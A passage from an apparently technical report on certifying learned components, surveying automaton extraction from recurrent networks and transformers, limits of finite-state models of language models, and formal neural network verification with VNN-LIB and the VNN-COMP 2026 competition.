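The guarantee applies only to sequences from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose an engineer draws 5,300 samples from factory logs in which one history in 100,000 contains a restart during an alarm. The one-state automaton that accepts everything would pass about 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee would still hold, because that automaton is wrong on far fewer than one history in a thousand, but the automaton would be useless for the one rule the factory cares about.

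Weiss and colleagues compared random sampling with their own cell-splitting method on two networks trained to recognise balanced brackets. Both networks had classified all of their roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly. Within 400 seconds, the cell-splitting method produced automata that handled nesting up to eight levels deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training sequences. Random sampling reached only two levels for one network and three for the other, with agreement of 87.12 and 94.19 per cent. Random strings over the alphabet of 26 letters and two brackets rarely contain deep, correctly matched brackets, so sampling seldom tests them. The cell-splitting method also found an unbalanced sequence that one of the networks wrongly accepted.

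Testing can also check automata extracted by another method. In 2022, Muškardin and colleagues used black-box testing to look for errors in such automata.

### Results on recurrent networks

Tomita introduced the standard benchmark in 1982, a set of seven regular languages over the symbols 0 and 1. One contains all strings without three 0s in a row, and another contains all strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The smallest automaton for each language has at most five states. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on each language and recovered the correct automaton from all seven networks, in under two seconds each.

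They also generated random languages over three symbols that needed ten states. Each layer of the networks had a hidden state of 50 to 500 numbers. On sequences of up to 1,000 symbols, the extracted automata agreed with the networks at least 99.8 per cent of the time on average. Most had 10 or 11 states, but one had 155. From a larger set of 54 random languages, the program recovered 36 exactly. Dividing each number's range into two intervals in advance, as Omlin and Giles had proposed, did not produce a complete automaton for the ten-state languages within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

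Extraction failed to produce a usable model of one network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, but it found errors that testing had missed. The network had classified all 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences correctly. Extraction quickly showed that it also accepted strings such as "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training sequences was close to chance, and the program then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

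*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared five types of recurrent network on the same seven languages, grouping hidden states instead of using L*. For most types, extraction became less successful as the language became more complex. By the paper's measure, a language is complex if it contains about half of all strings and if small edits move a string in or out of it. The even-numbers language is a clear example, because changing any one digit of an accepted string takes it out of the language.

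*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) describes a method that needs no equivalence queries. It runs a fixed set of strings through the network and builds a tree with one node for each prefix of those strings. For the alarm rule, the root would be the empty history, with branches to "alarm", "acknowledge" and "restart". The tree covers only the strings it was built from, so the method then merges two nodes if the network classifies them the same way and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.99). Merging "alarm, acknowledge" with the root, for example, would create a loop, so the automaton could classify histories of any length. A final step removes redundant states.

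With 300 strings of ten symbols for each language, this method recovered the correct automaton for six of the seven Tomita languages in every run. For the remaining language, it was fully correct in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.62 per cent, whereas clustering the hidden states gave only 57.35 per cent. The result depends heavily on the similarity threshold. When Merrill and Tsilivis lowered it to 0.5 for one language, the program merged so many nodes that the automaton accepted only the empty string.

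Merrill and Tsilivis found that extraction became easier if they continued training a network after it had stopped making mistakes. When two versions of a network had the same perfect score, extracting a correct automaton from the one trained longer took far fewer strings. They suggest that the extra training brings hidden states with the same role closer together.

A developer can also build a small number of states into the network from the start. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, add a fixed number of reference points whose positions the network learns during training. After each input, the network computes a probability of moving to each point. When randomness is set low, it nearly always moves to a single point, so it behaves almost like a finite automaton and a program can read its transitions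 directly. A network trained on the simplest Tomita language with ten points available used only as many as the smallest automaton needed. Only whoever trains the network can use this method.

### Game-playing policies

For control tasks, researchers extract a machine that gives an action in each state, because an automaton that only accepts or rejects describes an acting system poorly. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this for recurrent networks that play Atari games. A policy network receives an observation, updates its memory and chooses an action. They inserted a narrow layer that converts the network's memory and observations into a limited set of discrete codes. Each distinct memory code counts as a state, and each distinct observation code as an input symbol.

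The tests covered six Atari games as well as artificial tasks. In Pong, a machine with 3 memory states and 10 observations played perfectly. Pong may need hardly any memory, because the player does little more than move a bat to meet a ball. The small number of observations is perhaps more surprising, because they replace all the different images the network can receive. However, each observation is a code that a trained layer assigns to images, so a reader of the machine still depends on that layer.

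Such experiments can be heavily simplified. In a 2020 follow-up, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, the games ran without randomness, the program shrank the images to 80 by 80 grey pixels, and Pong had only three actions. The stated purpose was to make training and interpretation easier.

### Transformers

Encoder-only transformers such as BERT read a whole sequence at once and pass no hidden state from one symbol to the next. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) therefore trained a recurrent network to match the transformer's classification of each sequence and its final internal values. They then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network and measured how often the resulting automaton agreed with the transformer. About half of the sequences in each dataset belonged to the language, so guessing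 would give about 50 per cent agreement.

| Language | Transformer agrees with language | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Strings without "000" | 100% | 100% |
| Odd runs of 1s followed by even runs of 0s | 92.2% | 97.3% |
| Brackets nested up to four levels | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Even number of 0s and of 1s | 53.1% | 75.7% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 99.6% |

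Extraction worked well where the transformer had learned the language. In most cases where it had not, the automaton agreed with the transformer on between 69 and 76 per cent of sequences, and some automata had around 30 states for rules that a person could write with fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer memorised sequences instead of learning the rule. They may be right, but the automaton for divisibility by 3 disagrees with the transformer on almost a third of sequences, so some of its states may come from the extraction.

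The parity row shows that an automaton can match a network closely even when the network has not learned its task. The result is puzzling because the automaton came from an intermediate recurrent network that agreed with the transformer only half of the time.

Bracket languages need a richer model if nesting has no limit. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract visibly pushdown grammars, which match each closing symbol with its opening symbol at any depth. They present this as work in progress. Their method needs only the network's yes-or-no verdicts, so it works on any type of network. It replaces equivalence queries with random sampling and uses Angluin's formula to set the sample size. Queries to the transformer were slow, so they set both *e* and *d* to 0.05, which requires only about 74 samples in the first batch.

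Da Silva and Yovine's main experiment used a small transformer trained on balanced brackets. An earlier method for such grammars assumes that the network rejects every badly matched sequence, so it never runs those sequences through the network. Under this assumption, they extracted the correct grammar, with two rules, after 136 membership queries. They then dropped the assumption and ran the badly matched sequences too. The transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 tested, and the extracted automaton grew from 2 states to 53.

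The proportion is not an error rate, because the learning algorithm chose sequences partly on the basis of its earlier results. But the two-rule grammar clearly described the transformer poorly, even though it was correct for every well-matched sequence in the comparison sample. A provider who published the grammar would be declaring the rule the transformer was supposed to learn.

### Language models and agents

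These experiments used small networks, small alphabets and languages for which the correct answer was known. The largest alphabet in the main experiments of Weiss and colleagues had 38 symbols. Wang and colleagues point out that L* does not scale to large alphabets. Its table needs a row for every combination of state and symbol, so extracting a three-state automaton from a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 300,000 rows.

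A factory could avoid this by choosing a small alphabet of events. For its maintenance agent, the events might again be alarm, acknowledge and restart, with ordinary code translating the agent's log into those symbols. To answer a membership query, an engineer would recreate a history in a test system and check whether the agent requests a restart. At 20 seconds a test, the 5,300 samples for one equivalence query would take about 29 hours to run, which would be practical for a company.

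The answers would also vary, which is a harder problem. A language model may respond differently to two alarm texts that the code translates into the same symbol, or to the same text on two occasions. L* cannot tolerate this variation. If the agent requested a restart after "alarm, alarm" in a single test, the row for that history would match the row for the empty history. L* would then build a model in which a second alarm cancels the first. The engineer could repeat each test many times and take the majority answer, but this would take much longer and hide the occasional forbidden restart.

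State merging has an apparent advantage for agents because it can work from a fixed set of recorded sequences, and agents produce plenty of logs. But the version that Merrill and Tsilivis tested also needs the network's hidden states, which a company that rents its language model usually cannot see. Without them, a program would have to decide which histories to merge based on what the agent did next in the log. If every alarm in the log was acknowledged before the agent had a reason to restart the machine, the log does not show whether the agent would restart it while an alarm is pending.

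## Whether a finite-state model can capture a learned component

Researchers have recovered correct automata from small networks trained on simple rules, but it is less clear whether a finite-state model could ever support a declaration about a large learned component. The argument about this has four premises:

1. A network on a digital computer with bounded memory has finitely many configurations, so some finite-state machine matches it exactly.
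2. A machine can support a certificate only if it is small enough for somebody to check.
3. Its states must mean something, so that an engineer can recognise the unsafe ones.
4. It must match the network on inputs that nobody sampled.

A sceptic accepts that an exact machine exists but argues that, for a large network, no machine will meet the other three conditions together. This seems right for a whole language model. The argument is less convincing for narrow components, partly because the conditions on meaning and faithfulness are stricter than they need to be for a certificate.

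### Finitely many configurations

If a recurrent network's hidden state is *D* numbers of *k* bits each, it has at most 2^(*kD*) possible values. An automaton with that many states can therefore represent the network, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025). For 50 numbers of 32 bits each, that is about 10^481 states.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats each text that fits in a language model's context window as a state. With a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a window of *K* tokens, there are *T* + *T*² + … + *T*^*K* states. The model's probability for each next token becomes the probability of moving to the text with that token added. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The result is a Markov chain, a machine with probabilistic transitions that depend only on the current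 state. The construction works for any kind of network because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

Zekri and colleagues wrote down the whole transition table of a toy model trained on 40 binary digits, each determined by the previous three. With two tokens and a window of three, the model has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, so they could prompt it with every possible text.

Such a table applies to only one set of settings. At a temperature of 1, the toy chain settled into its long-run pattern after 300 steps, but at 0.2 it had not settled after a million. Rounding is another complication. A floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions, so Bergsträßer and colleagues assume a fixed order. On a commercial host, other customers' requests can affect the rounding, so an exact machine would have to include those requests.

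### Rice's theorem and bounded devices

Rice's theorem, which concerns programs with unlimited memory, seems to rule out certificates of behaviour altogether. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of what programs compute, unless all programs have that property or none do. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) applies the theorem to networks powerful enough to simulate any program.

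The theorem does not strictly apply to a bounded device. A deterministic device with *N* configurations and no new input must stop or repeat a configuration within *N* steps, and after a repeat it follows the same loop forever. An examiner could therefore watch it for *N* steps to find out whether it ever does anything forbidden. If the device receives inputs, the examiner could try every input symbol in every configuration. Both checks take a finite time, but nobody can work through 10^481 configurations.

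Even for programs with unlimited memory, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all of them. Somebody may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe.

### Comparing networks with automata

Marzouk and de la Higuera show that no algorithm can decide whether an idealised recurrent language model is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. In the idealised model, numbers can have unlimited precision. The proof has four steps:

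1. Such a network can simulate any computer program, because it can store a memory of any length in the digits of a single fraction.
2. One number in the hidden state stays at 0 until the simulated program halts, and then becomes 1.
3. While that number is 0, the network ends its output with probability ½ at each step and otherwise adds another "a". A string of *n* symbols therefore has probability 1/2^(*n*+1).
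4. An automaton with a single state gives the same probabilities. The two are equivalent exactly when the program never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

It follows that no algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata, because a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent. Comparing them only on strings up to a given length is decidable, but it is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time.

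A more favourable result covers networks whose probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1. An algorithm can decide whether such a network and the automaton differ by more than *c* in the probability they give any single string. It lists strings until their total probability is at least 1 − *c* under both models. Any other string then has a probability of at most *c* under each model, so the two probabilities cannot differ by more than *c*.

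Two models agree only weakly if all we know is that they assign similar probabilities to each string. Suppose one model spreads its output evenly over a million strings and the other over a different million. They have no strings in common, yet the probabilities they assign to any string differ by at most one in a million.

With a limit on length, even this comparison is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow several paths for the same string. Unlimited precision is not the cause, because the proof needs only two bits for each number in the network, and the network in the proof does not use its memory. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) similarly notes that a computer can compare two deterministic automata in polynomial time, but no known method does this for nondeterministic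 ones. A provider who publishes a finite-state model should therefore choose a deterministic one if possible.

### The size of the machine

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens has (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 possible inputs of full length. A trillion computers, each checking a trillion inputs a second, could check about 3 × 10^31 of them in a year. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Zekri and colleagues estimate about 10^9632 possible transitions, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text.

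Most of these inputs are gibberish, but the number of plausible texts is still enormous. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates it at about *T* × *b*^(*K*−1), where *b* is the number of words that could reasonably come next. Even if *b* is only 10, a context of 1,000 allows about 10^1004 texts.

But these counts are only upper limits on the size of the smallest exact machine, so a large count does not prove that the machine must be large. By Myhill and Nerode's definition, two texts share a state if the network always gives the same answer when the same continuation is added to each. A network that always answers "accept" therefore needs only one state, however many inputs it can receive.

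Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this for some simplified transformers, in which each attention head, the part that looks up other positions in the text, selects exactly one position. They construct transformers that accept only sequences in which a huge counter runs through all its values. The size of these transformers grows polynomially with a number *n*, but the shortest sequence they accept has at least 2^(2^*n*) symbols.

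An automaton that accepts at least one sequence must accept one with fewer symbols than it has states, because a longer path visits some state twice and the loop can be cut out. The equivalent automaton therefore needs more than 2^(2^*n*) states, which is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. Under standard assumptions, deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one sequence takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and deciding whether two of them are equivalent is just as hard.

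These transformers are worst cases built by hand. Bergsträßer and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether training produces transformers this compact. They suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot hold large counters and might be easier to verify.

An exact finite-state machine for a real language model would probably be enormous. Two conversations share a state only if the model gives the same probabilities for every continuation of both, and an extra comma in one conversation is probably enough to change at least one of those probabilities.

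### What patterns transformers can recognise

Small models would be more plausible if transformers could only follow simple patterns, and there is some theoretical support for this. Transformers in which each attention head selects one position and can only look backwards recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are regular languages that can express the order of events but not counting in repeating cycles. The rule against restarting a machine during an unacknowledged alarm is star-free, but a rule that sends every second housing to manual inspection is not, because it requires counting in twos.

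Such results depend heavily on the assumptions, as the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains. With softer attention, which averages over many positions, a transformer can check whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, which no finite automaton can do for strings of unlimited length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) finds that one type of transformer with ordinary floating-point numbers accepts exactly the star-free languages in which the order of symbols does not matter. This would exclude even the alarm rule.

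In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained models. They trained small transformers on inputs of 8 to 256 symbols. In a second experiment, they trained on inputs of at most 32 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 256. They also tested five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off.

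No theory predicted all the results. The most accurate one models a transformer as a program for counting earlier symbols. It correctly predicted the results for 16 of 19 tasks in the first experiment, 13 of 16 in the second and 12 of 17 for the pretrained models. Across the theories, predictions that a task was hard were much more reliable than predictions that it was easy. The small transformers learned to compare the numbers of 1s and 0s, even on longer inputs, but the pretrained models failed at this. All the models failed at parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even). The small transformers could not fit their training data for parity, which suggests that the obstacle was the training process.

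Given these results, a buyer has good reason to doubt a declared automaton that relies on a language model to send every tenth housing for inspection. The provider should do the counting in ordinary code.

### States without names

Each state in Zekri's chain is a readable text, while each state in an exact automaton for a recurrent network is a pattern of bits. The unsafe states are unlabelled in both, and there are so many states that most would be unidentified, the problem ISO/IEC warns about.

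However, some checks require an engineer to know only what the symbols (alarm, acknowledge and restart) mean, not what each state means. Suppose an extracted automaton for the maintenance agent's restarts has 200 states, and nobody knows what state 117 represents. A program can run this automaton in parallel with the three-state automaton for the alarm rule, which gives at most 600 pairs of states, and then search for a reachable pair that includes Broken. If there is none, the extracted automaton never allows a forbidden restart.

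This works for any property that someone can express in those symbols, but not for the camera's most important property, because the classifier receives pixels and "cracked" is not one of its input symbols.

### The taxi experiment

The faithfulness condition is the hardest to test, because usually nobody knows the correct automaton. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, chose a task where they did know it. They used records of taxi rides to build routes through Manhattan, each consisting of an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". The state of a ride is its current intersection together with its destination, and the street map has 4,580 intersections, so the correct automaton has about 21 million states.

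They trained transformers to predict the next turn on three sets of routes: shortest routes, shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. The models' most likely next turn was legal almost every time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of origin and destination.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why a next-step test can mislead. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random still proposes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

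Their own measures follow Myhill and Nerode and compare longer continuations. Compression measures whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. Distinction measures whether the continuations it allows after routes to different states differ in the right way.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
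|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with altered lengths | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from 6,400 journeys generated by the random-walks model. It contained streets with impossible directions and streets that passed over others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the strange streets.

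The errors mattered when the model had to take a detour. In one test, the researchers replaced some of the model's chosen turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing 1 per cent of turns reduced the shortest-routes model's share of valid routes from 99 to 66 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent reduced it to 6 per cent. The random-walks model still completed 51 per cent of routes with three-quarters of its turns replaced.

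If a provider had published the street map as a finite-state model of the shortest-routes transformer, the next-turn test would have supported that model almost perfectly. A buyer who relied on it would still have had trouble when a road was closed.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) raised the compression score on the random-walks data to 0.71 with a different training objective. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports better compression and more robust detours. The incoherence therefore results partly from how developers train the model. Even so, a score of 0.71 means that two routes to the same state led to different continuations in 29 per cent of cases.

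*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. It changed values inside the random-walks model and found that the model contains a faithful map and uses it to navigate. It attributes the failures to the mechanisms that locate the model on the map and guide it, and a map reconstructed from the outputs cannot separate these causes. If this is right, some internal states do have a meaning, which is encouraging for interpretation. But a declaration about the model's behaviour would still have to cover the navigation errors, because they affect the route a passenger takes.

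### Small, probabilistic and sound models

The best way to answer the sceptic is to give up on an exact model of the whole network and model only its behaviour on a narrow task, for which a small model may be enough. Suppose the code around the maintenance agent passes the language model only the last ten events, each of them an alarm, an acknowledgement or a restart. There are then 88,573 possible histories, including the empty one, and an engineer could test them all in about three weeks at 20 seconds each. This assumes that each type of event is always worded the same way and that the model always gives the same reply to the same history.

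Training data also matters in narrow tasks. Vafa and colleagues tested two models that play the board game Othello. The one trained on computer-generated games did well on both measures and played almost perfectly after detours, while the one trained on championship games failed. Perhaps the computer-generated games covered more unusual positions.

If the replies vary, a probabilistic automaton can describe them. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose a method for one-layer transformers. They rewrite the attention calculation as running totals, which a recurrent network can update. They then build a table with a row for each beginning of a sequence and a column for each ending. Each cell contains the network's output for that combination. A standard matrix factorisation turns the table into a weighted automaton, which has a number attached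 to each transition. They also bound the automaton's error.

The table grows quickly with vocabulary size. It has 364 rows for three symbols and beginnings of up to five symbols, but about 10 billion for 100,000 tokens and beginnings of up to two tokens. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer.

They also propose a test of whether a model's outputs come from a distribution within a distance *ε* of a given automaton's. They only sketch the proof, and one step relies on another test to reject distances between *ε*/3 and *ε*, where that test has no guarantee. Even a sound test would allow the probability of any one event to differ by up to *ε*/2, because the distance adds up the differences over all strings. With *ε* = 0.02, an automaton that never restarts a machine during an alarm could pass even if the agent did so in nearly 1 per cent of sessions. The provider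 should therefore declare the tolerance along with the automaton.

A third reply is that a finite-state model can be useful without being exact if it is sound, meaning that it allows everything the system can do. A sound model may also allow things the system never does, but if it cannot reach a forbidden state, neither can the system. For example, an engineer can represent the agent's language model as a single state in which it may request any action at any time. This representation is sound for every language model, and the engineer can combine it with a model of the purchasing code to prove that no order goes through in Manual.

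A crude finite-state model that allows the agent to make any request cannot show that the agent chooses sensibly. To show that, the engineer would have to exclude some requests from the model and prove that the network never makes them. An automaton extracted from samples does not provide this proof.

### Memory, tools and a changing environment

An agent that can write notes and read them back is harder to model than a network that gives one answer. Altabaa and colleagues point out that a transformer that writes intermediate text can simulate any computation, given enough steps. With unlimited room for notes, Rice's theorem would apply. A real disk is finite, so an exact finite-state model still exists, but it stops being exact if the operator adds a second disk. It would also need an enormous number of states, since a one-megabyte file alone can have about 10^2,400,000 different contents.

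When an agent uses tools, whether a state's label is true can depend on events outside the agent. If the supplier cancels an order without telling the factory, the label "gearbox ordered, visit not booked" becomes false even though nothing inside the agent has changed. Changes to the tools also make the automaton less faithful. If the supplier redesigns its website, the agent will no longer receive the replies sampled in last month's tests, and a new tool adds symbols for which the automaton has no transitions.

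A small model can still work if ordinary code reduces each tool's reply to one of a few values, such as "in stock", "out of stock" and "no answer", before the language model sees it, though the agent then loses details that might have been useful. A probabilistic model works worst, because its probabilities describe the environment the samples came from. A sound model works best, since it can allow for the supplier accepting, refusing or ignoring any order at any time, but the engineer can then prove less from it.

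### Which parts of the packaging line fit

On the packaging line, the best candidates are the parts that programmers wrote.

| Part | A faithful finite-state model | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PackML machines | Their published states and transitions | Broken equipment |
| Camera's control code | Its modes, including "Unqualified product" | Changes that no signal reports |
| Purchasing code | The line's mode, the day's spending and any approval | Whether an order is necessary |
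| Agent's language model | One state in which it may request anything | How it chooses |
| Image classifier | One state in which it may accept or reject any part | Whether the part is cracked |

The purchasing code is the most useful part to model. If it records the day's unapproved spending in cents up to €2,000, there are 200,001 possible totals. Three modes and an approval that is either present or absent bring this to about 1.2 million states, which a program can search completely. The search covers every request the language model might make.

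The classifier retains nothing between photographs, so an exact finite-state model of it needs only one state. But the model would also need an entry for every possible photograph, and at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^2,500,000 of them.

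## Declarations proved as mathematical properties

Nobody can list a classifier's answers to 10^2,500,000 photographs, but a program can sometimes prove that one statement holds for a huge number of them at once. A supplier could declare that property and include the proof, without modelling anything else the network does.

### Properties over a region

Such a property usually has the form "for every input *x* in region *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in *Y*". For the packaging line's camera, *X* might be every photograph that differs from a certain photograph of a cracked housing by at most one grey level per pixel, and *Y* might contain only the answer "reject". This region contains about 10^500,000 photographs, but describing it takes only a lowest and a highest value for each pixel.

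VNN-LIB is the standard format for writing these properties. The network stays in a separate file, normally in the ONNX exchange format, so that engineers can verify the same file they deploy (Roy, Antony and colleagues, *VNN-LIB 2.0*, 2026).

A VNN-LIB query describes a violation of the property, and a program called a verifier searches for an input that fits the description. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the property holds. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

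### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and computes

*y* = max(0, 2*a* − *b*) − max(0, *a* + *b*).

Each "max" is a neuron of the common ReLU type, which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. The supplier declares that *y* is never more than 1. After a line with the format's version number, the query could read:

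```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

Here X[0] is *a* and X[1] is *b*. The last line describes the violation, an output above 1.

The simplest way to look for a proof is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through each step of the calculation:

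1. 2*a* − *b* lies between −1 and 2, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2.
2. *a* + *b* lies between 0 and 2, and so does the second neuron's output.
3. *y* therefore lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2.

This is true but does not settle whether *y* can exceed 1. For *y* to reach 2, the first neuron would have to output 2, which requires *a* = 1, and the second would have to output 0, which requires *a* = 0. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs.

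Splitting the problem into two cases by the sign of 2*a* − *b* restores the connection. The sum *a* + *b* is never negative, so the second neuron always outputs *a* + *b* and needs no split.

- If 2*a* − *b* is negative or zero, then *y* = −(*a* + *b*), which is at most 0.
- If 2*a* − *b* is positive, then *y* = (2*a* − *b*) − (*a* + *b*) = *a* − 2*b*, which is at most 1.

*y* is therefore at most 1 everywhere. It equals 1 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the supplier could not truthfully declare an upper limit below 1.

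### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. Interval arithmetic is sound because its range includes every output the network can give, just as a sound finite-state model allows everything the system can do. A verifier is complete if it can prove or disprove every property, given enough time. Interval arithmetic on the whole region is incomplete, since it can prove *y* ≤ 2 but can't settle *y* ≤ 1. Splitting into cases on every neuron whose sign is uncertain is complete, because each case leaves a linear formula that standard methods can solve.

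Each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, so ten can produce as many as 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce as many as about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers therefore try to use fewer splits, mainly by computing tighter bounds.

One way is to carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. Write *z* for 2*a* − *b*, which lies between −1 and 2. On that range, max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line ⅔(*z* + 1). This gives

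*y* ≤ ⅔(2*a* − *b* + 1) − (*a* + *b*) = ⅓*a* − (5/3)*b* + ⅔ ≤ 1,

which proves the property without any split. For the lower limit, max(0, *z*) never falls below ½*z*, so *y* ≥ −(3/2)*b* ≥ −1.5, which is also exact. The slope of ½ matters here. A slope of 0 or 1 would be equally sound but would prove only *y* ≥ −2, so good verifiers search for the best slopes automatically. In a network with many layers, small gaps between the lines and the neurons accumulate, and the verifier usually has to split after all.

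Probably no method can avoid this growth for every network. One problem set in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) turns 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks with one hidden layer. Each network has an input that violates the property exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known method does.

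### Improvements to the format

The first version of VNN-LIB was too loosely specified for a certificate that might depend on it. According to Roy and colleagues, it had no exact grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, and did not specify the type of number. The type matters because a deployed network computes with rounded numbers, whereas many verifiers treat them as exact.

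Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, types and a mathematical definition of what each query means. Roy and colleagues checked the standard's consistency with Agda, a proof checker. A query can now refer to several networks, which might help with software updates. For example, the camera's supplier could declare that, over a certain region, the new network's score differs from the old network's by at most 0.01, and a verifier could try to prove it.

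ONNX still has no formal definition of what its operations compute, and it keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB in terms of what any version of ONNX must supply, such as its number types and the function each model computes. They stress that engineers should record the versions of both ONNX and VNN-LIB. A declaration would also need the network's fingerprint, because a VNN-LIB query deliberately does not identify a particular network file.

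Writing the property is still laborious. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) points out that even toy specifications have an extremely large number of variables. A specification for the packaging line's camera would have 1,048,576 input variables, one for each pixel. The paper presents a compiler that produces VNN-LIB queries from a more readable language.

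### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

For years, the standard test for verifiers was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft. The lowest of its five outputs determines the advice. A property might be that the network never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can write such a condition as a few inequalities.

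Researchers published ten properties for these networks in 2017. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a time limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property for 139 and found a counterexample for the other 47, so about a quarter of these plausible safety claims were false.

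The main track of the competition had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Solved by the winner |
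|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Size alone clearly does not determine the difficulty, since the largest network, VGGNet16, was easier than transformers with less than a thousandth of its parameters. Some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons uncertain. The shares are also hard to compare, because the organisers of some sets had removed the easy problems. For traffic signs, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, so no verifier proved any property.

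Almost all the image problems concern robustness, meaning that a small change to a photograph does not change the answer. A robust answer can still be wrong, so researchers also report certified accuracy, the share of test photographs that a network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no allowed change alters the answer. One competition network, trained to make such proofs easier, classified 84 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66 per cent, for changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each pixel. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57 per cent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35 per cent. A supplier who wants a proof that covers larger changes may therefore have to accept a less accurate classifier.

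### Errors in the verifiers

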